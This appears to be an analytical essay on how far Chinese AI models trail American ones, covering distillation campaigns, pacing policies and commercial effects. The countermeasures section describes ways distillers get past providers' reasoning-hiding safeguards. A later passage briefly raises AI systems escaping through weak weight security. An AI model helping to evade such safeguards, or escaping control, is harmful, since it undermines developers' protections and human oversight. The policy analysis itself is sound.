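| Plan A | Train only in inspected data centers and below a shared ceiling, and open its research to outsiders | Proposal without government backing |
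| Draft treaty | Stop training above 10²⁴ operations, seek approval above 10²² and end banned research | Proposal without government backing |

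## How large the American lead is and what keeps Chinese developers close

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. American companies can accept a limit more easily when their Chinese competitors are further behind. How those competitors keep up also matters, because a developer that depends on copying American models needs new ones to copy.

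The lead is the number of months since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. It can be shorter than the lead, because copying is quicker than inventing, or longer if the follower is short of chips.

### Dating equal scores

The usual measure of the lead is how long ago an American model first did as well as today's best Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model's score and calculates how long ago the best American model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had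 released in March 2023. When Epoch's data end, in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was about eight months.

Four later measurements use different tests. Epoch now also compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Britain's AI Security Institute made a similar comparison, according to NDTV. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla is an advocate for open models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The US government's testing office, CAISI, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on a set that included private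 tests, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

| Measurement | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Leading Chinese open-weight models and older closed models | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
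| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that open and closed models can complete | 4.4 |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | about 8 |

CAISI's higher figure may come partly from its private tests, since developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen. DeepSeek had presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to recent American models, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older. V4 Pro did better in mathematics, where it nearly matched the best models. CAISI also concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder, which suspects CAISI of a political agenda, disputes this because an index from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap.

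These figures are all imprecise. Epoch gave GPT-5.2 a score of about 152, with a plausible range of 149 to 157. In 2026, eight points corresponded to about four months, so the uncertainty in a single score can shift the estimated lead by months.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured, since it shrinks when a strong Chinese model is released and grows until the next one. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July, shortly after its release, but that newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cited an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggested that the gap could reach nine months.

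All these methods miss models that a company has finished but not released. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to Epoch's average, which makes the lead about nine months. The two months are a personal estimate, since outsiders rarely know when a model was ready. Epoch's average is the better guide to commercial competition, because customers can't buy an unreleased model. But a company can use its unreleased models in its own research, so the nine-month figure is the better guide to the race to build the next model.

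### User ratings and percentages

Chinese models look stronger on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. In July, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the parts of websites that users see, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It also placed above Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.8, in the broader text ranking.

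Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went further and concluded that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* gives the figure behind this: in March, Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent. In its 2025 edition, the Index took this comparison from Arena ratings. On that kind of scale, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is

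P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the difference in rating. If the 2026 figure uses the same scale and the best models score around 1,500, then 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and voters would choose the American model about 56 percent of the time. That is a small margin, but it can hide a real difference in ability. Voters preferred GPT-5 to its much cheaper sibling GPT-5-mini by about the same margin, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), although small models of this kind do quite a bit worse on some tests. Most requests are too easy to separate two good models.

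Percentages also depend on where a scale starts. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the percentage gap would shrink even though the votes hadn't changed. Bloomberg Intelligence reported a record-low gap of 6 percent in July, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. Yet in late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one scored 65, a gap of 28 percent. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, and new American models had come out, but the different scales probably explain most of the disagreement. None of these percentages can be used to measure the lead in months.

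Trump has claimed that the US leads China in AI by a year or more. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the lead at "only six to nine months", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The measurements support Sacks's estimate. The lead was a year or more in early 2024, and the difference in computing power would suggest a lead of about that size today.

### The lead that compute implies

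The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated the lead from compute instead of test scores. According to ChinaTalk, IFP started from the premise that the leading American developers have access to roughly 16 times as much AI compute as their Chinese competitors, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculated that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.

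Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio. If R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, IFP's figures imply

lead in months ≈ 13 × log R / log 16.

Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three and a quarter months to the predicted lead. If the true ratio were 10, the predicted lead would be about 11 months, so the estimate does not depend heavily on the exact number of chips. It depends more on the assumption that developers in both countries are equally good at turning compute into better models. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers, which does not directly improve the next model.

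Chinese models are less than 13 months behind American ones, and IFP credits distillation with narrowing the gap by about 6.5 months. By the formula above, that equals two doublings, the same benefit as four times as many chips. IFP calibrated its figure on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, similarly found that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

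If compute implies a lead of 13 months and distillation recovers 6.5 of them, the remainder matches the gap that Epoch measured. That leaves no room for other ways of catching up, yet Chinese developers surely gain something from published research, cheaper data and their own ideas. If unreleased models make the true lead nine months, all these channels together, including distillation, account for only four months. China's dependence on American progress is probably several months, but the evidence isn't enough to tell whether it is four or eight.

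Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a 12-to-24-month lead by closing loopholes in its chip rules and stopping distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both measures. The lower end is in line with IFP's estimate. By the same formula, a 24-month lead would require a compute advantage of about 170 to 1, but 80,000 Hours puts American production of AI computing power at about 50 times China's. A two-year lead would therefore probably need something besides chips, such as American models speeding up their developers' research.

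### Distillation campaigns

Distillation is one form of fast-following, which means progressing more cheaply by learning from a leader's products, methods and data. Distillation has become more valuable as American developers have increased the share of their computing resources spent on techniques related to reinforcement learning, from a twentieth in early 2024 to more than half now. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and a follower can collect the successful answers without running the failed attempts. Hindustan Times describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it learned from 800,000 examples produced by the company's strongest model.

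Distillation works well only when the model being trained is fairly large. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into models of different sizes, the largest scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8, but the smallest scored 28.9. Distillation also helps most with skills for which a developer has not yet built its own training process, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Epoch guesses that distilling a broad range of skills can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

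American companies began to publish the scale of the practice in 2026. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026), who leads a Georgetown University center on security and technology, cited Anthropic's February disclosure that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and focused on coding by AI agents.

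By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba alone accounted for 151 million exchanges in three months, which targeted software engineering and other long tasks. Xiaomi gathered its customers' coding sessions. On September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency publicly accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. Just Security quotes an earlier accusation by OpenAI that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had hidden their access behind third-party services.

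Most of these numbers come from companies that want protection from the competitors they accuse, but there is independent evidence that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, and found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use, with encouragement from Beijing. The Straits Times carried the investigation as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which notes that distillation is not illegal. In July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

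American developers also distill. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data. The blog Interconnected objects to treating all Chinese laboratories as distillers when only a few of them have been accused.

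### Countermeasures

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, the most useful part of an answer for a distiller, and run automatic checks for attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that its model refuses to answer. It says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI says testers it asked to recover hidden reasoning used to succeed 54 percent of the time and now succeed less than 1 percent.

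Even a 99 percent cut, from 180 million messages to 1.8 million, might leave distillers with a useful amount. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 for each of its 13 million exchanges. At that length, 1.8 million messages would contain some 14 billion tokens, and about 4 billion are enough to distill R1. The comparison overstates how useful the messages would be, because R1's outputs include its full reasoning. However, Anthropic can base its percentage only on the collection it detects.

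ChinaTalk describes several ways around the new barriers. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their users' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and models trained on the reconstructions improved dramatically. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers have to see which files an agent edits and which commands it runs, and a distiller can check the resulting code by running it. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways past its safeguards.

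Blocking access also doesn't undo what Chinese developers have already learned. The Washington security think tank CNAS (2026) argues that every generation of American models they distill gives the whole Chinese industry lasting gains.

It will be hard to tell from the size of the gap whether the countermeasures have worked, because they arrived in the same months as tighter limits on renting advanced chips. Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to those chips. If Chinese models do fall nine months behind, either the countermeasures or the rental limits could be the cause.

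### Cheaper ways to repeat a discovery

A follower also saves money by knowing what works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of that on the final training runs of the models it released. Much of the rest paid for experiments, including failed ones. A competitor that learns which experiments succeeded can run fewer of its own. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

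The saving has limits. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't learn everything they need by watching American companies. Even a developer that knows exactly what to copy still has to train a model, and if that takes three months, the leader has three more months to advance.

Developers can also buy some of the leader's training materials later, for less. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are sets of practice tasks, such as repairing a program, with a way to grade each attempt. Frontier companies pay extra for the newest environments, which sellers often offer more widely and cheaply some months later. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical example of two identical laboratories, one of which waits, pays a tenth of the price for the same training, and can spend the savings on something else. Nobody appears to have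 measured how many months this saves.

Knowledge also travels through published papers, conversations and researchers who change jobs. Some of it reaches American developers, who can read Chinese papers and study open-weight models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, add smuggled chips, espionage and the help that Chinese engineers get from American models in their daily work. Theft of a model's weights is the hardest of these to include in an average lead, because the thief would have that model's abilities at once, however large the lead had been.

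### Whether Chinese efficiency explains the small gap

Another explanation is that Chinese developers, short of chips, have learned to do more with fewer. There is good evidence of their skill. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan argued that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that American researchers recognize genuine innovations in Chinese papers. A well-known example is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. When Z.ai's fairly small GLM-5.3 rivaled leading American models in August, the simplest explanation, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, was that the company was very good at its work.

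For efficiency to close the gap, though, Chinese developers would have to find improvements faster than American ones, or keep more of the benefit. Epoch doubts that they do either. Testing a new method takes a lot of compute, so companies with more chips can try more ideas. They also benefit more from inventions like the transformer, which save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. When Chinese companies publish their best methods, American companies can adopt them too, which leaves the ratio between the two sides unchanged.

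These arguments make it unlikely that efficiency alone offsets a compute gap of ten or sixteen times. Efficiency may still help, and a large discovery could change this conclusion. Epoch admits that its evidence is limited.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, may provide a useful test of IFP's estimate for distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. One report attributed the ban to fear of the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost attributed it to Zhang's view that copying Claude can at best keep narrowing the gap and is unlikely to put ByteDance ahead. If ByteDance stays within about six months of the American frontier while keeping to the ban, IFP's estimate is probably too high. The test would be imperfect because ByteDance also runs a cluster of Nvidia's best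 chips in Norway.

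## What happens to the lead if American developers slow down

A common rule is that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Amodei wrote in September that pacing among democracies would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. David Sacks, quoted by 80,000 Hours, thought the lead was so short that "every month counts".

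The rule is too simple, because Chinese developers' progress depends partly on American developers' work and would probably slow if American models stopped improving. If only America slows down, its lead shrinks, but more gradually than the rule implies. If both countries stop, the gap in capability stays the same. If American companies develop at full speed but release their models later, their actual lead may even grow, although customers would see a smaller one for a while.

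### Catching a leader that has stopped

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the Texas A&M University economist Gan calculates how long a leader could stop before the follower caught up. Gan assumes that the follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month. Diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader, closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G, the follower's capability grows by a + δG per month.

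Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG).

Starting from a gap of G₀, the solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower catches up when the gap reaches zero. Setting G(t) to zero and taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀/a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. Diffusion accounts for u/(1 + u) of the follower's progress at that moment.

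The same quantities give the lead. A follower that has been keeping pace covers a distance of G₀ at speed a + δG₀, so it is L = G₀/(a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead leaves only u:

T*/L = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

The ratio is 1 if the follower learns nothing from the leader, and it rises with u. Catching up takes longer than the lead because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, until only its own research moves it forward.

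If the lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the ratio is 2. That requires a u of about 3.9, which means diffusion accounts for about 80 percent of the follower's progress. After the leader stopped, the follower would close about 40 percent of the original gap in the first three months, but only about an eighth of it in the last three.

If the lead is four or eight months and the catch-up time is still 12, the answer changes a lot:

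| Lead | u | Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Time to cover the gap by own research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15.8 | 94% | 67 months |
| 6 months | 3.9 | 80% | 30 months |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 58% | 19 months |

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about 12 months to catch up if the United States halted. That estimate is a judgment, since nobody has observed such a catch-up. Gan's formula gives the share of Chinese progress that would have to come from diffusion for the estimate to be right. If the lead is only four months, the share is nearly all of it, which is hard to believe when American developers adopt Chinese companies' inventions.

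Chip counts suggest a catch-up time shorter than 12 months. In the fuller version of Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute. The 12-month figure implies that Chinese developers do as much research of their own as 1.7 percent of American compute would allow. IFP's estimate of a 16-to-1 American advantage would give them about 6 percent, enough for their own research to run at about a quarter of the American speed. In a similar case that Gan tried, also with a six-month lead, the follower caught up in 9.1 months. Nine months therefore looks like a better estimate than 12, though it is still longer than the lead.

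### Slowing without stopping

A leader that continues at a reduced speed ν adds ν to the gap each month, while the follower takes away a + δG. The gap moves toward the level at which the two balance,

G* = (ν − a) / δ.

If the leader advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research (ν ≥ a), the follower never overtakes it. If the leader is slower, the follower eventually passes it, unless the leader reaches its goal first.

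In the six-month example, the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's original speed, so American developers could slow by almost 80 percent without ever falling behind. But at half speed, the gap would shrink toward 37 percent of its original size and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about seven, leaving the United States less time to react if it learned of a Chinese advance. At a tenth of their original speed, American developers would lose the lead after about 16 months.

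Gan also states the threshold as a share of the leader's compute. A leader at full speed devotes half its compute to capability research, but it would keep its lead if it devoted at least 0.86 percent. That is half of the 1.7 percent above, so it depends on the same assumption of a weak follower. With IFP's 16-to-1 ratio, the minimum would be about 3 percent.

A proposal from the AI Futures Project comes close to that minimum. It would require companies to use 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. The safety research would probably lead to some further capability gains, since the two kinds of research overlap, but the companies would have little room for error if Chinese developers were better than the chip counts suggest.

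### The cost of limits and safety rules

ChinaTalk also concludes that the United States has more room to slow down than people commonly think. It argues that limits on what goes into AI development, such as how much compute a company may use or how far it may use AI to automate research, would shrink American companies' lead but probably not eliminate it. ChinaTalk sees this as a reason to think the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

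Under the IFP formula, halving American research compute would shorten the predicted lead by only about a quarter, from 13 months to about nine and three-quarters. If fast-following continued to close half of the predicted lead, the actual lead would fall from six and a half months to about five.

A larger, tenfold cut in research, from half of a company's compute to 5 percent, would shorten the predicted lead by almost 11 months under the same formula, leaving only about two months. Fast-following could reduce it further. The lead would take time to shrink, because the formula describes the lead that a given ratio of compute eventually produces. But the AI Futures Project thinks domestic pacing can gain about a year at most if China does not join in.

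Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025) is about much lighter rules, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These mainly concerned published safety policies, tests for catastrophic abilities, reports to the government and protection for whistleblowers. Alexander estimated that such testing might cost OpenAI $25 million, about a tenth of a percent of the $25 billion or more needed to train a future model. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer to 1 percent, and outside audits and chip tracking might add another 1 percent.

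Alexander started from a tenfold American advantage in compute, which he equated to a lead of one to two years. If rules made training 2 percent more expensive, America could train a model 9.8 times as large as China's biggest instead of ten times. By IFP's formula, this would shorten the lead by about three days. Alexander also considered the case where the estimate was ten times too low and there were ten such rules. Together they might double the cost of training, which would shorten the lead by more than three months and could change the outcome of a close race.

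The argument is convincing for the laws Alexander had in mind, but it has little bearing on the proposals of late 2026, several of which limit speed directly. Even a rule that costs almost no money can delay a company by months. Alexander partly anticipated this objection, conceding that much stricter rules might one day slow American AI substantially, perhaps just as China solves its chip shortage in the 2030s.

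Some rules might help America stay ahead. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights, and better protection would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal the weights and for AI systems to escape. Rules on using AI could do more damage than rules on developing it. Alexander gives the example of a Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess AI systems for discrimination every year. Small organizations might give up on AI altogether, and Alexander expects China to compete hardest in putting AI to practical use.

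### Domestic rules when the rival races

A government would want a slowdown to lower the chance of a catastrophe as well as to keep the lead. But a rule that makes American AI safer can make the world less safe if Chinese developers continue at full speed.

Gan tests this in a scenario that starts when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to reach that end point, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during that time. The follower learns about safety half as fast. These figures are inputs for a worked example, taken partly from the AI Futures Project, and do not measure the real danger.

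Gan then simulates several policies that the AI Futures Project has described. A monthly risk ceiling would slow a company whenever assessors judged its current work too dangerous. Under a lag rule, researchers could get help only from AI models that had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Looking at the leader alone, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent and the lag rule lowers it to 68. With the follower racing, both make the total risk worse:

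| Leader's policy while the follower races | Total risk if the first to finish ends the other's danger | Total risk if both continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Lag rule | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The ceiling and the lag rule slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, using systems that are just as capable but less safe. The follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points in the race to 47 under the ceiling. Fixed limits on compute instead spread the delay over the whole period.

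This is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which prefers the risk ceiling if a government can run it well. The group favors the ceiling because it slows development late, when the group argues that haste is most dangerous and AI can help most with safety research. Its partial answer is to set the ceiling according to what the United States could achieve alone and relax it if China sped up. Gan's simulation, by contrast, fixes the follower's path in advance.

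The risk figures depend heavily on what happens when the leader finishes. The table's middle column assumes that the follower is no longer a danger after that point, for example because the leader uses its AI to defend everyone. If the leader cannot end the danger, every policy in the table leaves a very high risk, and a year's pause by America alone achieves little.

### Full speed, but later releases

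When a company delays a release but keeps developing, its competitors have to learn from older models. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies holding their models back for an extra six months. If fast-following American models is worth about six months to Chinese developers, they lose roughly as much time as the delay appears to give them. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or possibly widen. mtslive's *America First* makes a similar point about pacing public releases, but relies largely on what American AI companies say about Chinese copying.

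Gan does not model release delays, but the same equation can show their effect if diffusion comes only from released models. In the six-month example, the best public American models would not improve for six months, and Chinese developers would close about two thirds of the gap that customers could see. American releases would then resume at the old speed, and the visible gap would gradually return to six months. American companies' unreleased models would be another six months ahead, for a true lead of 12 months.

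The real gain would be smaller, because weights can be stolen, methods can leak and researchers can change jobs before a model is released. *Interconnected* casts doubt on confident predictions that delaying or limiting American releases will soon end large-scale distillation.

Delaying a model's release gives companies time to find faults before the public uses it, but safety researchers get no more time before the next, stronger model exists. To give them that time, a government would have to limit development too.

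### Stopping together

If both countries paused, neither would lose ground to the other. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month joint pause with continued safety research reduces the total risk to 27 percent, barely lower than the 29 percent that America could achieve alone. The advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. After 12 months, a unilateral pause would let the follower overtake the leader, but a joint pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7 percent, and one of 36 months to 2.3 percent. These figures again assume that the first to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

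The gap would stay fixed only if Chinese developers also stopped adopting American methods. If both countries ended their own research but Chinese companies kept distilling existing American models, Gan's equation implies that the gap in the six-month example would halve about every five months. If each country instead halved its own research speed, the gap in capability would shrink to half its size, but the lead in months would stay the same because both countries would be moving more slowly.

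A long pause also creates a future danger, because both countries would keep installing chips and a company that resumed work would have far more compute than before. Gan calculates that a follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen models at the start of a joint pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. The AI Futures Project worries that AI could advance extremely fast if an agreement collapsed with that much compute available.

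### If Chinese developers copy less than these estimates assume

Weaker diffusion can help or hurt the leader. If the United States halved the rate at which Chinese developers learn from American ones, without affecting Chinese research, Gan's catch-up time would lengthen from 12 months to 14.9. But if the rate is already half of what Gan assumed and the lead is still six months, Chinese research must be stronger than Gan thought, and the catch-up time is only 9.1 months. If there is no diffusion at all, the catch-up time equals the six-month lead.

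The case for release delays would weaken most if Chinese developers hardly needed American models. A six-month hold would then give them most of six months to compete against older products while they continued to make progress on their own. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to changes in its architecture and denies that distillation was responsible, though the company has an obvious reason to say so. Alexander's argument would be much less affected, since a 2 percent cost is small however Chinese developers make progress.

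Followers can also overtake leaders. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Lawfare cites this case to argue that AI doesn't work like a race because knowledge leaks too easily. Chinese developers might do the same with an American discovery if they had enough compute.

### If Chinese compute grows

Gan's minimum research share keeps the lead indefinitely only if research capacity grows at the same rate in both countries. If China's grew faster, a speed that was safe at first would eventually be too slow. Selling China large numbers of advanced chips could have the same effect much sooner. Alexander cites an IFP projection in which such sales would reduce the American advantage to about two to one. By IFP's formula, a two-to-one advantage gives a lead of little more than three months, which would leave almost no room for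 a slowdown.

Losing access to overseas compute could slow Chinese developers too. IFP estimates that nearly a quarter of China's AI compute came from machines rented abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing all overseas compute could stretch the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Kyle Chan told VOA that limits on compute mostly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models, whereas measures against distillation affect smaller updates sooner.

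Huawei's chips may eventually fill the gap. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. China's other strengths are less likely to matter during a slowdown of a year or so. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that extra power cannot make up for missing chips and memory. Qian also cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025.

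### If AI research accelerates itself

The greatest uncertainty is how much AI will speed up AI development. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. If he is right, formulas based on earlier years may understate the value of a one-month lead.

In Gan's scenario, the same compute produces ten times as much research progress at the end as at the beginning. The leader needs about 15 months to get halfway and only about three more to finish. A rule that made companies wait 90 days would barely reduce their compute, so it would barely change the result of Alexander's calculation. But near the end, it could delay as much progress as the leader made in the first 15 months.

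If AI speeds up its own development, ChinaTalk's two policies would have opposite effects on the American lead. Companies that delayed releases could use their best models internally while competitors had nothing new to copy, so the lead might grow quickly. Limits on automated research would take away that advantage, and a Chinese company that reached the same level without such limits could pull ahead before American companies could respond.

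Developing AI at full speed would not guarantee a larger American lead. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If China could steal a superhuman system soon after an American company built it, the company's lead would disappear almost at once. Slowing down while improving security as fast as possible might leave the United States further ahead when such systems were built.

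## What American companies would lose and gain commercially

American AI companies have different interests in an agreement with China. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models whose weights they keep private. Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines publish the weights of some models. Nvidia is also the leading chipmaker, and its biggest customers include cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing power. A much larger group, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Cursor, builds products on models that others have trained. Google belongs to three of these groups.

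On the morning of September 14, the first trading day after Amodei called for pacing, Nvidia fell more than 3 percent and an index of chip companies fell almost 6 percent, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose between 1 and 2 percent, according to Roytburg's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). Shares in the security company CrowdStrike rose 15 percent, which Exame's *A aposta de US$ 1 trilhão da IA enfrenta seu primeiro teste* (2026) attributed to fear of more AI attacks.

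Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the cloud companies could stop building data centers and collect the returns on those they already had. One day's trading is weak evidence for this, because oil prices and bond yields were also rising, and Amazon, the largest cloud company, fell. Cloud companies also can't stop at will, because they have existing commitments. Moody's estimates that the five largest have $2.8 trillion in leases and purchase contracts that do not appear on their balance sheets, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026).

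### Effects on each group

| Group | Incident channel | Release delay | Joint cap on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model developers | Staff and legal costs | Later sales of new models; most computing bills continue | Lower training costs, slower growth |
| Open-weight developers | Hard to report incidents in copies they don't run | Longer testing, since they can't recall a published model | No limit until they reach the cap, so time to catch up |
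| Chipmakers | Almost none | Small, since training continues | Fewer orders for training chips |
| Cloud providers | May have to report incidents on their servers | Customers use older models for longer | Less building and more cash, or idle capacity if demand falls |
| Companies building on others' models | Earlier warning of attacks | A wait for better tools | Slower improvement, but less rebuilding of products |

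The incident channel could easily pay for itself. Suppose it costs a large developer $20 million a year, and an early warning would cut the damage from a $10 billion incident by a tenth, saving $1 billion. The channel would then be worthwhile if such incidents happened more than once every 50 years on average. But much of the saving would go to the victims, and the developer would benefit only if it would otherwise have had to pay for the damage.

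A joint cap could take two forms with very different commercial effects. A speed limit would slow everyone, leaving American models ahead. Under a fixed ceiling, the leaders would stop when they reached it and Chinese developers would catch up. Customers would then choose between equally capable models, and many would take the cheapest. Closed-model developers would therefore do much better under a speed limit, while companies that buy models might prefer the ceiling.

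Nvidia would lose from either a slowdown or a cap on AI development. It had $216 billion in sales in its last fiscal year, at a gross margin that recently stood near 75 percent, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*. It has also promised to invest up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic, so a slowdown could reduce the value of its investments as well as its sales. Nvidia is spreading its risk, and in September it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, as the German financial site finanzen.net reported in *Tech-Aktien stürzen ab* (2026). Under a cap, companies would also still need chips to serve their existing models.

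### Cheap Chinese models

Chinese developers charge much less than American ones, but the advertised prices exaggerate the difference. Developers charge by the token, and some models use many more tokens than others to do the same job. The cost of a task is the number of tokens it takes multiplied by the price of each. In August, The Brooks Review's *How much intelligence does a dollar actually buy?* (2026) estimated this for the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index:

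| Model | Developer's country | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US | $50 | 32,000 | $1.61 |
| Claude Opus 5 | US | $25 | 37,000 | $0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | $30 | 26,000 | $0.78 |
| Kimi K3 | China | $15 | 48,000 | $0.72 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | $4.40 | 43,000 | $0.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | $0.28 | 78,000 | $0.02 |

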